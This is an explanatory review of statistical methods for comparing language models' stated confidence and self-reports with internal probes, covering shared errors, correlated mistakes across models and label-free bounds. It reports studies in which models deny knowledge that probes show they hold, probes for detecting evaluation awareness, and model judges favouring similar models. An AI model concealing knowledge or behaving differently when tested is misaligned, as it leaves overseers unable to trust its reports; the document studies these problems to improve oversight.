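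The limits assume that the size of the gap doesn't depend on the level of confidence, but here the gap falls from .5 on the question with the lowest internal confidence to 0 on the one with the highest. Plotting each difference against the average of the two readings reveals this pattern. At an internal confidence of .9, the upper limit would imply a stated confidence of 1.52, which is impossible. Eight questions are also far too few for precise limits, and the 95% interval for the upper limit runs from roughly .36 to .89.

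### Every score on the same eight answers

The table includes the scores from earlier sections. For the last four rows, a confidence of .5 or more counts as yes.

| Score | Value | Does a constant offset matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, stated minus internal | .26 | Yes |
| Faithfulness score | .74 | Yes |
| cMFG\*, four bins | .74 | Yes |
| Spearman's rho | .81 | No |
| Kendall's tau-b | .70 | No |
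| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma | .81 | No |
| Ordinary (Pearson) correlation | .80 | No |
| ICC, consistency | .49 | No |
| ICC, absolute agreement | .25 | Yes |
| Lin's concordance | .23 | Yes |
| ICC, one-way | .01 | Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | .01 | Yes |
| Limits of agreement | −.10 to .62 | Yes |
| Percent agreement | 62.5% | Only if answers cross .5 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | Only if answers cross .5 |
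| Krippendorff's alpha, yes or no | −.15 | Only if answers cross .5 |
| Gwet's AC1 | .46 | Only if answers cross .5 |

These eight answers show strong agreement (.81), weak agreement (.23) or none (0), depending on the score used.

The average squared gap between stated and internal confidence is .0988, and it splits exactly into three parts that explain most of the contrast between rank correlation and concordance. About 70% comes from the offset, since the model's stated confidence is higher than its internal confidence on average. Another 23% comes from the difference in spread, since the stated values cover .7 to .9 and the internal ones .2 to .9. The remaining 7% comes from imperfect correlation. All three parts lower concordance, but rho is still high because it measures little besides the last one.

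When correlation is high but concordance is low, a simple formula could convert the stated values into something close to the internal ones, provided the formula also works on new questions. When both are low, no such formula will help.

Like kappa, concordance falls when the questions are too similar. If researchers kept only questions 5 to 8, the average gap would shrink from .26 to .125, but concordance would drop from .23 to .08. Internal confidence varies less among those four questions, so even the smaller gap is large relative to that variation. A model tested only on easy questions could get a lower concordance than one tested on a mixture, even if it stated its confidence more accurately.

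Kappa is 0 because every stated confidence is above the .5 cutoff, so the stated signal is always yes and can't predict the internal signal. Other cutoffs give different values. Cutting both signals at .75 gives a kappa of .20. Cutting stated confidence at .85 and internal confidence at .55 splits each signal roughly in half, and the signals then match on seven of the eight questions, for a kappa of .75. Researchers who have to use a cutoff should choose the one the system will act on, such as the confidence below which it sends an answer to a human.

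### A chance term that needs the answer key

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a kappa-type measure for a related problem, measuring how similar two language models are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. The measure is meant to remove the agreement that comes from being right, so that what remains shows whether the models make the same mistakes.

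Their measure, CAPA, uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question. Observed agreement is the chance that the models would pick the same option if each drew one at random according to its probabilities. Researchers can compute this without knowing which option is right. Chance agreement is different:

A_e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

Here m is the number of options, and a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If researchers have only the chosen answers, they use the models' accuracies as a₁ and a₂, and they need labels in both cases.

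An example from the paper has two questions with two options each. The first model gives option A a probability of .9 on one question and .8 on the other, and the second model gives it .7 and .6. Observed agreement is .61. If A is correct on the first question and B on the second, a₁ and a₂ are both .55, chance agreement is .505 and CAPA is .21. If A is correct on both, a₁ is .85 and a₂ is .65, chance agreement rises to .605, and CAPA falls to .01. The models' outputs are the same in both cases, but in the first case both models favor the wrong answer on the second question.

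This separation is useful when labels are available. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for the models' accuracy (partial correlations of .35 to .65). One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

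CAPA can't do the same for self-reports of feeling, since nobody knows the correct answers. Kappa can still be computed, because its chance term uses only how often each signal is yes. Goel and colleagues reject kappa for multiple-choice tests, partly because "option A" means something different in every question. That objection doesn't apply here, because "yes, I am conscious" has the same meaning throughout. They also give a version of kappa that works with probabilities and needs no labels. Its value is .01 for the two questions above, whichever options are correct. But without the correct answers, kappa can't distinguish two signals that are both right from two that share a mistake.

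### When nearly every answer is a denial

*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) compared models' yes-or-no self-reports with the outputs of classifiers that read their activations. The study tested eight open models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. Its main set had 51 questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" Each question also had a negated form and versions about humans and about language models in general. Other sets covered emotions and the senses.

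The stated signal was the model's probability of replying "Yes". For the internal signal, Kaiser and Enderby trained classifiers to predict from the model's activations whether the true answer to a question was yes, using questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. To stop the classifiers from merely predicting the model's next word, they repeated the training questions with instructions to always answer "Yes" or always answer "No". They also added questions about topics such as making explosives, where a model has probably learned to deny knowledge it has.

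The models attributed consciousness to humans but denied being conscious themselves, and the most reliable classifier, a logistic regression, gave similar results. On the main questions about humans, Qwen3-32B's stated probability of yes averaged .97, and the classifier's averaged .98. The next table gives the averages for questions about the model itself. Its last column, computed from those averages, shows how often the two signals would match if they were unrelated from question to question.

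| Model and questions | Stated yes | Classifier yes | Agreement if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, main set | .12 | .07 | .83 |
| Qwen3-32B, emotions | .00 | .04 | .96 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, main set | .22 | .20 | .67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, emotions | .03 | .00 | .97 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, main set | .09 | .15 | .79 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, emotions | .00 | .11 | .89 |

The averages are close, but the signals may still differ on which questions are exceptions. For Qwen3-32B on the main set, the averages and standard deviations are compatible with a probabilistic kappa anywhere from about −.1 to .6. The emotion questions show hardly any variation to correlate. If a model had learned to deny every feeling, and a classifier leaned towards "no" on any question about a machine's feelings, the two would match almost perfectly.

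Adding the questions about humans would raise kappa without solving this problem. Suppose Qwen3-32B's two signals were unrelated within the 51 questions about humans and within the 51 about the model. Kappa for all 102 would still be about .78, because both signals are usually yes for humans and no for the model. It would show that both signals distinguish humans from language models, which is much easier than tracking differences in the model's own state.

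The better evidence comes from cases where the signals should disagree. When the instructions forced Qwen3-32B to answer "Yes", its stated probability of being sentient rose to about 1, but the logistic regression's estimate stayed below .25. A second type of classifier rose from about .15 to .79, and Kaiser and Enderby reasonably took its closer agreement with the model as a sign that it was less reliable. On new questions about fraud and hacking, where the model denied having knowledge, the logistic regression gave probabilities close to 1 that the true answer was yes. The logistic regression can therefore contradict a denial, and the fact that it usually doesn't when the subject is sentience is some evidence that the models aren't lying.

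This evidence is about honesty, which Kaiser and Enderby distinguish from accuracy. Their classifier estimates what the model treats as true. If training led a model to treat the claim that language models have no experiences as true, both signals would be "no" whether or not the claim was correct.

Their questions about senses other than sight give a clearer case of agreement on something false. Llama 3.1 70B can't hear, touch, smell or taste, but its average stated probability of yes was .58 and the classifier's was .54. For the same questions about language models in general, the averages were .12 and .06. The written reasoning of other models suggests why. When Qwen3-32B was asked whether it could hear rhythm in music or speech, its reasoning treated "you" as the user and discussed human hearing. Its stated probability of yes and the classifier's were both 1.00.

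## Why two signals can agree and both be wrong

Qwen3-32B and its classifier agreed perfectly on a false claim when both gave a probability of 1.00 that the model can hear rhythm. An error that affects both signals raises the correlation between them without making either more accurate. The equations for the two signals show how large this effect can be.

### Two ways to get a correlation of .80

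The equations are S = T + C + e₁ for the stated signal and I = T + C + e₂ for the internal one. Suppose that the target state T, the shared error C and the two noise terms are all unrelated, and that the noise has the same variance, var(e), in both signals. S and I then vary together only because both contain T and C:

cov(S, I) = var(T) + var(C)

Each signal has a variance of var(T) + var(C) + var(e), so the correlation between them is:

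r(S, I) = (var(T) + var(C)) / (var(T) + var(C) + var(e))

T and C enter this formula in the same way, so replacing some of the target's variance with shared error leaves the correlation unchanged. It does change how well each signal follows the target:

r(S, T) = √(var(T) / (var(T) + var(C) + var(e)))

The table compares two cases in which each signal has a total variance of 1.

| | No shared error | Mostly shared error |
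|---|---|---|
| Variance of the target state | .8 | .2 |
| Variance of the shared error | 0 | .6 |
| Variance of the noise in each signal | .2 | .2 |
| Correlation between the signals | .80 | .80 |
| Correlation of each signal with the target | .89 | .45 |
| Correlation of the signals' average with the target | .94 | .47 |

If all the values follow a normal distribution, stated confidence puts two answers in the right order 85% of the time without shared error, but only 65% of the time when shared error dominates. Averaging the signals hardly helps in the second case because it reduces only the noise.

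Collecting more answers doesn't help tell these cases apart. Two signals give researchers three numbers (the variance of each signal and their covariance), but the equations have four unknowns, the variances of T, C, e₁ and e₂. Even with unlimited data, researchers would learn only that var(T) and var(C) add up to .8, so the correlation of each signal with the target could be anywhere from 0 to .89.

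Factor analysis, which infers hidden quantities from the correlations between measurements, has the same problem. *A Novel Bayesian Approach for Latent Variable Modeling from Mixed Data* (2018) counts four unknowns and three equations for a hidden factor with two measurements, even without shared error. The unknowns are how strongly each measurement follows the factor and how noisy each one is. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2025) likewise finds no unique solution for two uncorrelated factors with two measurements each. A third signal helps only if it doesn't also contain C.

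The signals can even correlate negatively with the target if their shared error tends to be high where the target is low. Popular misconceptions could have this effect, since a familiar falsehood may raise both signals on questions the model is likely to get wrong. Suppose the target has a variance of .2, the shared error has a variance of 1.2, and their covariance is −.3. With the same noise as before, the two signals still correlate at .80, but each correlates at −.22 with the target.

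### Cues in the question

Suppose a model is good at science and poor at history. A probe could predict fairly well which of the model's answers are correct by recognizing science questions, and the model could state high confidence on those questions because they are about science. The signals would agree, and both would be too high on the science questions that the model gets wrong.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that many published error detectors work largely in this way. These detectors use a model's activations or token probabilities to predict whether its answer will be wrong. The researchers distinguish information about the question, which any reader could use, from information about what the model knows. On one dataset, Llama 3 8B's accuracy tended towards 0 or 1 depending on the subject,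 so the subject alone was enough to predict many of its errors. The format of a question is another cue, because guessing gets at least half of two-choice questions right. The researchers estimated how well such cues alone predict errors and subtracted this from each detector's performance. They found that existing detectors rely heavily on these cues, which do not carry over well to new kinds of question.

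The subject of a question helps predict whether the answer will be right, so using it isn't always a mistake. But when the subject is misleading, two signals that both rely on it will both be wrong. This can happen on an easy history question if the model is usually weak at history, or in a new dataset where the model's strengths differ.

A signal can pass some tests without carrying any information about the model. The SelfAware dataset is meant to test whether models recognize questions they can't answer, but Seo and colleagues point out that it labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable for every model. A stated signal and a probe could agree on all such questions just by distinguishing personal and philosophical questions from factual ones.

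Formatting can mislead a probe too. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examines probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout typical of benchmarks and failed to generalize to free-form prompts. If the model's reports of being tested depended on the same layout, they would agree with the probe for the wrong reason.

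Cues in the question don't fully explain either confidence signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* controls for them in Gemma 3 27B. The model's activations at the end of a multiple-choice question, before it had read the options, predicted neither verbalized nor token confidence. Both signals must therefore have depended on how the model processed the options, though a familiar name among the options could still mislead both.

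### One poor estimate behind both signals

Verbalized and token confidence might also agree because both draw on the same internal estimate, which could be poor. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* looked for a common source in Gemma 3 27B. The model answered factual questions with four options. In a separate run, it was given each question again with its own answer and chose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers fitted linear probes to the activations at the last token before the answer, when the model had processed the options but not yet chosen one.

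The two signals correlated at .37, so each accounted for about 14% of the variance in the other. Adding the activations raised the share of variance explained by 27 percentage points for verbalized confidence and 45 for token confidence. But once the activations were included, neither signal explained more than another .3 percentage points of the variance in the other. Nearly everything the signals have in common can therefore be read from the activations.

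A probe trained on those activations to separate right from wrong answers reached an AUROC of only .59, where .5 is chance. Gemma may contain more information about correctness than this probe found, since token confidence reached .63 and a different kind of probe might do better. Verbalized confidence reached .53. If a new prompt made both signals follow these activations more closely, they would agree more but might be little better at identifying wrong answers.

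Recalibration doesn't solve this problem. The same paper used 1,000 labeled questions to convert four models' confidence labels into better probabilities. Expected calibration error fell from .16–.27 to .03 or less, but AUROC stayed between .53 and .60. Two signals can therefore be right and close to each other on average, yet give little help in deciding which answers to trust.

Verbalized confidence also adds little once token confidence is known. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a median of only 2% of what the two signals together explained about which answers were right was unique to verbalized confidence. If a user already knows that an answer's token confidence is high, the model also saying it is "almost certain" should barely change how much they trust the answer.

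Sampling consistency can fail along with the other two signals. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same in every repeated sample, and checks for this with 15 samples. Such an error has a sampling consistency of 1. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites that study's finding that semantic entropy detected these errors with an AUROC of .46, compared with .88 for other errors. A result near or below chance is expected because an answer that never changes has the lowest possible entropy whether it is right or wrong.

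Written reasoning seems to make a model's mistakes more alike. Althoubi tested two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with or without reasoning. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. Althoubi then computed the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem would be identical:

| Test | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
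|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, open-ended mathematics | 8B | .38 | .51 |
| MATH-500, open-ended mathematics | 32B | .30 | .49 |
| GPQA-Diamond, four-option science | 8B | .65 | .77 |
| GPQA-Diamond, four-option science | 32B | .61 | .74 |

The probability rose in all ten combinations of model and test. When the comparison was limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, it rose in all nine combinations with enough data. With reasoning, the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from .37 to .14. A reasoning model's repeated answers are therefore more often right, but when they are wrong, comparing them is less likely to reveal the error.

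Reasoning can reverse what an internal signal predicts. With reasoning off, higher token confidence in the final answer predicted that the 8B model was right, but with reasoning on, it predicted that the model was wrong.

### A standard self-description

Training can teach a model a standard self-description, such as a denial of all feelings, and both signals may reflect it. Such descriptions can be very consistent and still be a poor guide to behavior. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models from 17 developers a questionnaire about tendencies such as refusing ambiguous requests and adding disclaimers. Each model rated itself 30 times on each of 300 items. Contreras found five traits, each measured by a scale of 10 to 29 items.

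The scales had an internal reliability of at least .93, which means the items in a scale ranked the models in much the same order. But the items would also produce similar rankings if they all drew on the same learned self-description. Each item is like another signal that contains C, so adding more items raises reliability without making the scale more accurate.

Contreras also collected 2,500 of the models' responses to ordinary requests. Three other language models each judged all the responses except those from its own developer's models, and 151 people rated a subset of 300. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

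| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |

Self-reports had an average correlation of only .09 with human ratings. Noise in the human ratings can't explain most of this disagreement. Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings, yet its self-reports correlated slightly negatively with them. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

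Responsiveness, or how well a model adapts to and engages with a request, may be a case of shared error. Models' self-reports of responsiveness correlate at .53 with model judges' ratings but at only .18 with human ratings of the same behavior. A researcher who compared the self-reports only with the judges' ratings might conclude that the models know themselves fairly well. Adjusting for the length, formatting and enthusiasm of the responses did not remove the link between self-reports and judges' ratings. Contreras suggests that training gives models a coherent "helpful assistant" self-presentation without making their behavior match it. The judges were trained similarly, so their ratings may reflect some of the same assumptions about what a helpful assistant is like.

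The evidence for that shared component is only suggestive. If a single trait explained all three measures, the correlation between self-reports and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed correlation is lower, at .18, but with only 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance. The difference between .53 and .18 is statistically significant (p = .04), but this is the result of one test, not corrected for the number of traits. Self-reports and judges show no similar agreement on the other four traits.

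The consistency of the self-reports also depended on the question format. The questionnaire included short scenarios in which the model chose what it would do. How the models ranked on these scenarios was unrelated to how they ranked on direct ratings of the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −.07. Asking in more than one format is therefore a better check than adding items in the same format.

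### Probes that learn from the model's own writing

A probe can pick up whatever distinguishes the texts used to build it. Martorell and Bianchi built their happiness probe from answers that each model wrote after instructions to be happy or sad, so it may detect how the model portrays a happy character. If the model's ratings also depend on how such a character would talk, the probe and the ratings will agree whether or not they measure a state of the model. Testing the probe on more text written under similar instructions can't rule this out, because the new text would contain the same portrayal.

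A model's report may also come from the words already in the conversation. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) added emotion directions to models' activations as they wrote, and found that in 98.7% to 100% of trials their later reports were the same as when they had only the resulting text. This is weak evidence about emotional reports in general, because these models hardly ever named an emotion. But if a report comes from cheerful wording and a probe responds to the same wording, their agreement shows only that the text is cheerful.

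### Different models, same mistakes

Using a different model as a second source removes errors that only one model makes, but models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. It used two public collections of multiple-choice results and compared the rates with those expected if models picked wrong options at random.

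| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | .60 | .33 |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | .42 | .13 |

The rate was above chance for every pair of models on HuggingFace and for 97.5% of pairs on Helm. It was higher for models from the same developer and for more accurate models. On Helm, the rate was about 5.5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, and 2.2 points higher when the two models shared a developer. On HuggingFace, developer and architecture mattered more than accuracy.

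Better models share more of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because some wrong answers are closer to the right one, and accurate models choose those more often. A weak model may guess among all three wrong options, so when both are wrong, two such models would match a third of the time. A stronger model can rule out the implausible options, which leaves the most plausible wrong one as its most likely mistake. If one wrong option attracts 75% of the errors and the other two share the rest equally, two independent models will match 59% of the time when both are wrong. That is almost exactly the average on Helm, so a rate of .60 doesn't by itself show that the models influenced each other or learned from the same source.

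A tempting wrong answer can also make signals from a single model agree. The answer is likely to have a high token probability and to recur when the model answers again, and the model may well state high confidence in it.

Errors in the training data are another common cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large training datasets contain many factual errors, which models have been shown to repeat, although later training reduces some common misconceptions. Models trained on much of the same text could learn the same falsehoods.

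Polling many models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but without an answer key nobody could tell which answer was right.

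In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether hard questions and tempting options are enough to explain such matches. They compared 18 models from six families in pairs, and for each pair they used the other 16 models to estimate how hard each question was and how tempting each wrong option was. Some pairs still failed together, and chose the same wrong options, more often than these estimates predicted. Models whose errors were more closely linked were more likely to approve each other's wrong answers when acting as judges, with rank correlations of about .51 on one test and .45 on another.

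This method needs labels to identify the wrong answers, and it can detect only errors that some models share more than others. If all 18 models had learned the same falsehood, then for any pair, the answers from the other 16 would make the question look hard and the false answer look tempting, so the pair's agreement would not seem unusual.

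## What can be bounded or estimated without labels

Comparing models can't reveal a falsehood they have all learned, but checking for contradictions sometimes can. A model that accepts both "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" is wrong about one of them, and researchers can tell without checking which number is larger. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses such contradictions to find a lower bound on how often two models share a mistake. Other methods estimate each signal's accuracy, but they need assumptions about how the errors are related that are hard to check without labels.

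### How often two readers accept the same falsehood

Gorbett and colleagues use the word *reader* for anything that accepts or rejects a claim, such as a model's own answer to "Is this claim true?" or a probe on its activations. *False agreement* occurs when two readers accept the same false claim. Its rate depends on the share of false claims that each reader accepts, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

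false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose one reader accepts 10% of false claims, the other accepts 5%, and their errors have a modest correlation of .3. If the errors were unrelated, both readers would accept .10 × .05, or 0.5%, of them. The correlation adds .3 × .300 × .218, or about 2.0%, which brings false agreement to about 2.5%, about five times the rate with unrelated errors.

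The error rates also limit how much the errors can overlap. False agreement can't exceed 5% here, because the more accurate reader accepts only 5% of the false claims. When false agreement is 2.5%, the other reader also accepts about half of those claims, so a system that sends disagreements to a human would catch only the other half.

The overlap also has a lower limit, but it is rarely useful. Two readers must share some errors if their error rates add up to more than 100%. Otherwise the limit is zero, as it was for every pair of probes in the study. Researchers need labels to calculate any of these quantities, since p₁ and p₂ are error rates on claims known to be false.

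### A minimum from contradictions

The label-free check uses *complement pairs*, pairs of claims in which exactly one is true. If two readers both accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The share of pairs where this happens is the *consistency floor*, which is a lower bound on false agreement.

Suppose two readers judge 100 complement pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both also accept the true claim. The floor on false agreement is therefore 6%, while the actual rate is 10%. In the other 4, both readers accept the false claim and reject the true one. These answers are consistent, so without labels the 4 pairs look the same as pairs that both readers judged correctly.

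Gorbett and colleagues prove that the readers' verdicts can't support a higher minimum without further assumptions. The proof considers one pair at a time:

| Claims that both readers accept | Is there a false agreement? |
|---|---|
| Both claims | Yes, whichever claim is false |
| Exactly one claim | Only if that claim is false |
| Neither claim | No |

The verdicts don't show which claim in a pair is true. False agreement would equal the floor if every claim in the middle row were true, and it would equal the share of all pairs with at least one jointly accepted claim if they were all false. Both possibilities fit the same verdicts.

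In the example, suppose the readers jointly accept exactly one claim in 84 pairs, both claims in 6 and neither in 10. False agreement could then range from 6% to 90%. The upper limit is high because any agreement could be a mistake.

The guarantee holds only if exactly one statement in each pair is true. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Europe" are both true, so a reader that accepts both has made no mistake. Gorbett and colleagues built their pairs from the structure of existing datasets, but anyone who uses the check on new material has to write the complements, and badly written ones could raise the floor above the true rate.

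### What different models share

The study tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. Its five datasets covered short factual statements, common misconceptions, questions about passages, inferences from one text to another, and the sentiment of film reviews. The two readers in each comparison came from different models, which gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

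One reader was each model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. The other was a linear probe trained on labeled claims. The main probe used the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, much like Martorell and Bianchi's happiness probe.

At the models' own thresholds, pairs of outputs had a false agreement rate of 30.2%, partly because many models answered yes too often. Gorbett and colleagues therefore adjusted each output's threshold so that it accepted as many claims as the probe did. The rates below are shares of false claims, averaged over all combinations.

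| | Outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Part expected if errors were unrelated | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Part due to correlated errors | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Correlation between the two models' errors | .25 | .28 |

The probes shared fewer mistakes because they made fewer. Their errors were no more independent than those of the outputs, and the difference between .25 and .28 is small enough to be due to chance. The comparison also favors the probes somewhat, since they were trained on labels and the outputs were not.

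A different type of probe, fitted with logistic regression, had a false agreement rate of 8.8%, compared with 14.5% for outputs with matching thresholds. The correlation between its errors was .12 higher than the correlation between the outputs' errors. Training both models' probes on the same examples may explain part of that difference, because the correlation fell by .043 when the researchers trained them on separate halves of the data.

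With the main probes, choosing models from different families lowered the error correlation from .36 to .26, but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the logistic probes, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. About half of false agreement comes from the error rates alone, so pairing a good model with a less similar but weaker one can increase it.

### How much the floor detects

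Four of the five datasets had usable complement pairs. The share of false agreement that the floor detected varied widely, depending on how the researchers set up the readers:

| Readers | Share of false agreement detected, across datasets |
|---|---|
| Outputs at their own thresholds | 71% to 98% |
| Outputs with thresholds matched to the probes | 30% to 78% |
| Probes trained on both claims in each pair | 5% to 77% |
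| Probes trained on one claim in each pair | 20% to 98% |

The floor works best for readers that give contradictory answers. A model that says yes to almost everything will accept both claims in many pairs, so the floor detects most of its shared mistakes. Training a probe on both claims makes it treat them as opposites, which removes the contradictions but not necessarily the errors. On the questions about passages, the floor detected only 5% of the main probes' false agreement. In another 73%, both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

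A low floor is therefore weak evidence that two readers share few mistakes, since both may simply be consistent. A high floor is much more informative because each joint contradiction contains a shared error.

Dividing the floor by the share of pairs with a jointly accepted claim gives a lower bound on the share of the readers' agreement that is mistaken. On the three datasets with longer texts, 8% to 37% of what a typical pair of outputs agreed on was false after adjusting the thresholds. Without labels, the floor could show only that 2% to 11% was false.

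The floor also doesn't identify the consistent mistakes. To help find them, researchers can rank the claims that both probes accept by how close the less confident probe's score is to the cutoff. When Gorbett and colleagues reviewed the 10% of agreements closest to the cutoff, 23% were false, compared with 10% in a random selection. The ranking needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes, but it misses errors that both probes make confidently. Ranking by the more accurate probe alone worked slightly better, although identifying that probe requires labels.

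### From two models to two signals in one

The formula for false agreement and the consistency floor apply to any two yes-or-no readers, so researchers could use them on a model's answer and a probe of the same model. The measured rates don't transfer. Two signals from one model depend on the same training and largely the same activations, so their errors might be more strongly correlated than those of two different models, though the study did not measure this.

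A similar check works for confidence. Suppose a model says that it is 90% sure Canberra is the capital of Australia and, when asked separately, 80% sure that it isn't. The correct probabilities must add up to 100%, so the stated confidences are too high by a total of 70 percentage points. If the token-based confidences for the same two claims are 80% and 70%, they are too high by a total of 50 points. Both measures are therefore overconfident on average over this pair, whichever claim is true. But a model that gives "Sydney" a confidence of 90% and "not Sydney" a confidence of 10% would pass the check despite being wrong.

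Reports of feelings need more care because some apparent opposites, such as "I am happy" and "I am sad", can both be false. "I have feelings" and "I have no feelings" are closer to being complements, if both use "feelings" in the same sense. For a model that tends to answer no, it would also help to count the pairs in which both signals reject both claims, since each signal must then have rejected a true claim. Such counts cannot detect a learned denial of all feelings if both signals consistently reject "I have feelings" and accept its negation.

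### Estimating accuracy by counting unknowns

Medical researchers often need to evaluate diagnostic tests without a definitive record of who is ill. They can use a *latent-class model*, which treats each person's true status as a hidden category and estimates the tests' accuracy from the pattern of results. The best-known versions are the Dawid–Skene and Hui–Walter methods.

The same approach could apply to a model's stated signal and a probe that each give a yes or no for a set of questions. A signal's *sensitivity* is how often it gives a yes when the true answer is yes, and its *specificity* is how often it gives a no when the true answer is no.

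Two signals can produce four patterns: yes–yes, yes–no, no–yes and no–no. The shares of the four patterns add up to 1, so only three are independent. But there are five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the share of questions where the true answer is yes), so many combinations of values would fit the data equally well.

Hui and Walter's solution is to add a second group of questions with a different share of true yes cases. This provides three more numbers but adds only one unknown, if the accuracy of each signal is the same in both groups. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain this kind of counting, which gives the following totals:

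| Design | Independent numbers observed | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two signals, one group | 3 | 5 |
| Two signals, two groups | 6 | 6 |
| Three signals, one group | 7 | 7 |
| Four signals, one group | 15 | 9 |

These totals assume *conditional independence*, which means that once the true answer is fixed, an error in one signal doesn't make an error in another more or less likely. If π is the share of true yes cases, the model then predicts:

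share of yes–yes = π × sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity₁) × (1 − specificity₂)

De Bronsvoort, Bagninbom and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, applied an extended version to 1,473 cattle. They estimated sensitivities of .85 and .84 for the two tests, with 95% intervals of about .66 to .99 and .66 to .97. The intervals are wide because few animals were infected. Intervals for self-reports would be wide for the same reason if the true answer were almost always no.

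Equal accuracy across groups is also a doubtful assumption for language models. A probe might work better on geography questions than on chemistry questions, and a model might be more overconfident about one subject than the other. If researchers avoid this by choosing groups that are too similar, the estimates become very unstable because the second group adds little new information.

### When the errors are not independent

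An extreme case shows what happens when conditional independence fails. Suppose a stated signal and a probe always give the same answer, and both are right 70% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no. If the true answer is yes for 80% of the questions in group A and 20% of those in group B, both will answer yes on 62% of group A and 38% of group B.

Two signals that are each right 70% of the time would often disagree if their errors were independent. If they always agree, a statistical model that assumes independence can explain this only by estimating that both are 100% accurate. It would put the shares of true yes cases at 62% and 38%, and it would fit the data perfectly even though its estimates are wrong.

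Researchers can add terms for the dependence between the signals, but each one is another unknown. With one term for true yes cases and another for true no cases, the example has eight unknowns and only six observed numbers, too few for a unique answer. A third group would bring both totals to nine, but equal totals don't guarantee one. If the true answer were yes for half of the questions in that group, both signals would read yes on 50% of them whether their accuracy was 70% or 100%.

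The choice of assumption can greatly change the estimate in less extreme cases. In an example from Lewis and Torgerson, 200 subjects took three tests, and on average 44% of the results were positive. The estimated share with the disease was 36.2% when the model allowed two of the tests to make related errors, but 18.3% when it assumed that all errors were independent. They also cite one of the few comparisons with a definitive test, in which the latent-class model estimated that 42% of 666 samples were positive, when the true figure was 54%, and overestimated the accuracy of the imperfect tests.

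*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) found that this overestimation was common in a larger simulation of four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. The simulation covered 504 combinations of accuracy, disease rate, sample size and dependence, with 1,000 datasets for each. A model that assumed independent errors overestimated the sensitivity of the related tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and sometimes by about 40. Its 95% intervals contained the true sensitivities only around 18% of the time. With 5,000 patients, this fell to about 5%, because more data narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to the true values.

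Checking how well the model fits doesn't reliably reveal the problem. A common method is to look for pairs of tests that agree more or less often than the model predicts. In the simulations, this method flagged the two related tests 12.1% of the time and the two unrelated tests 64.9% of the time.

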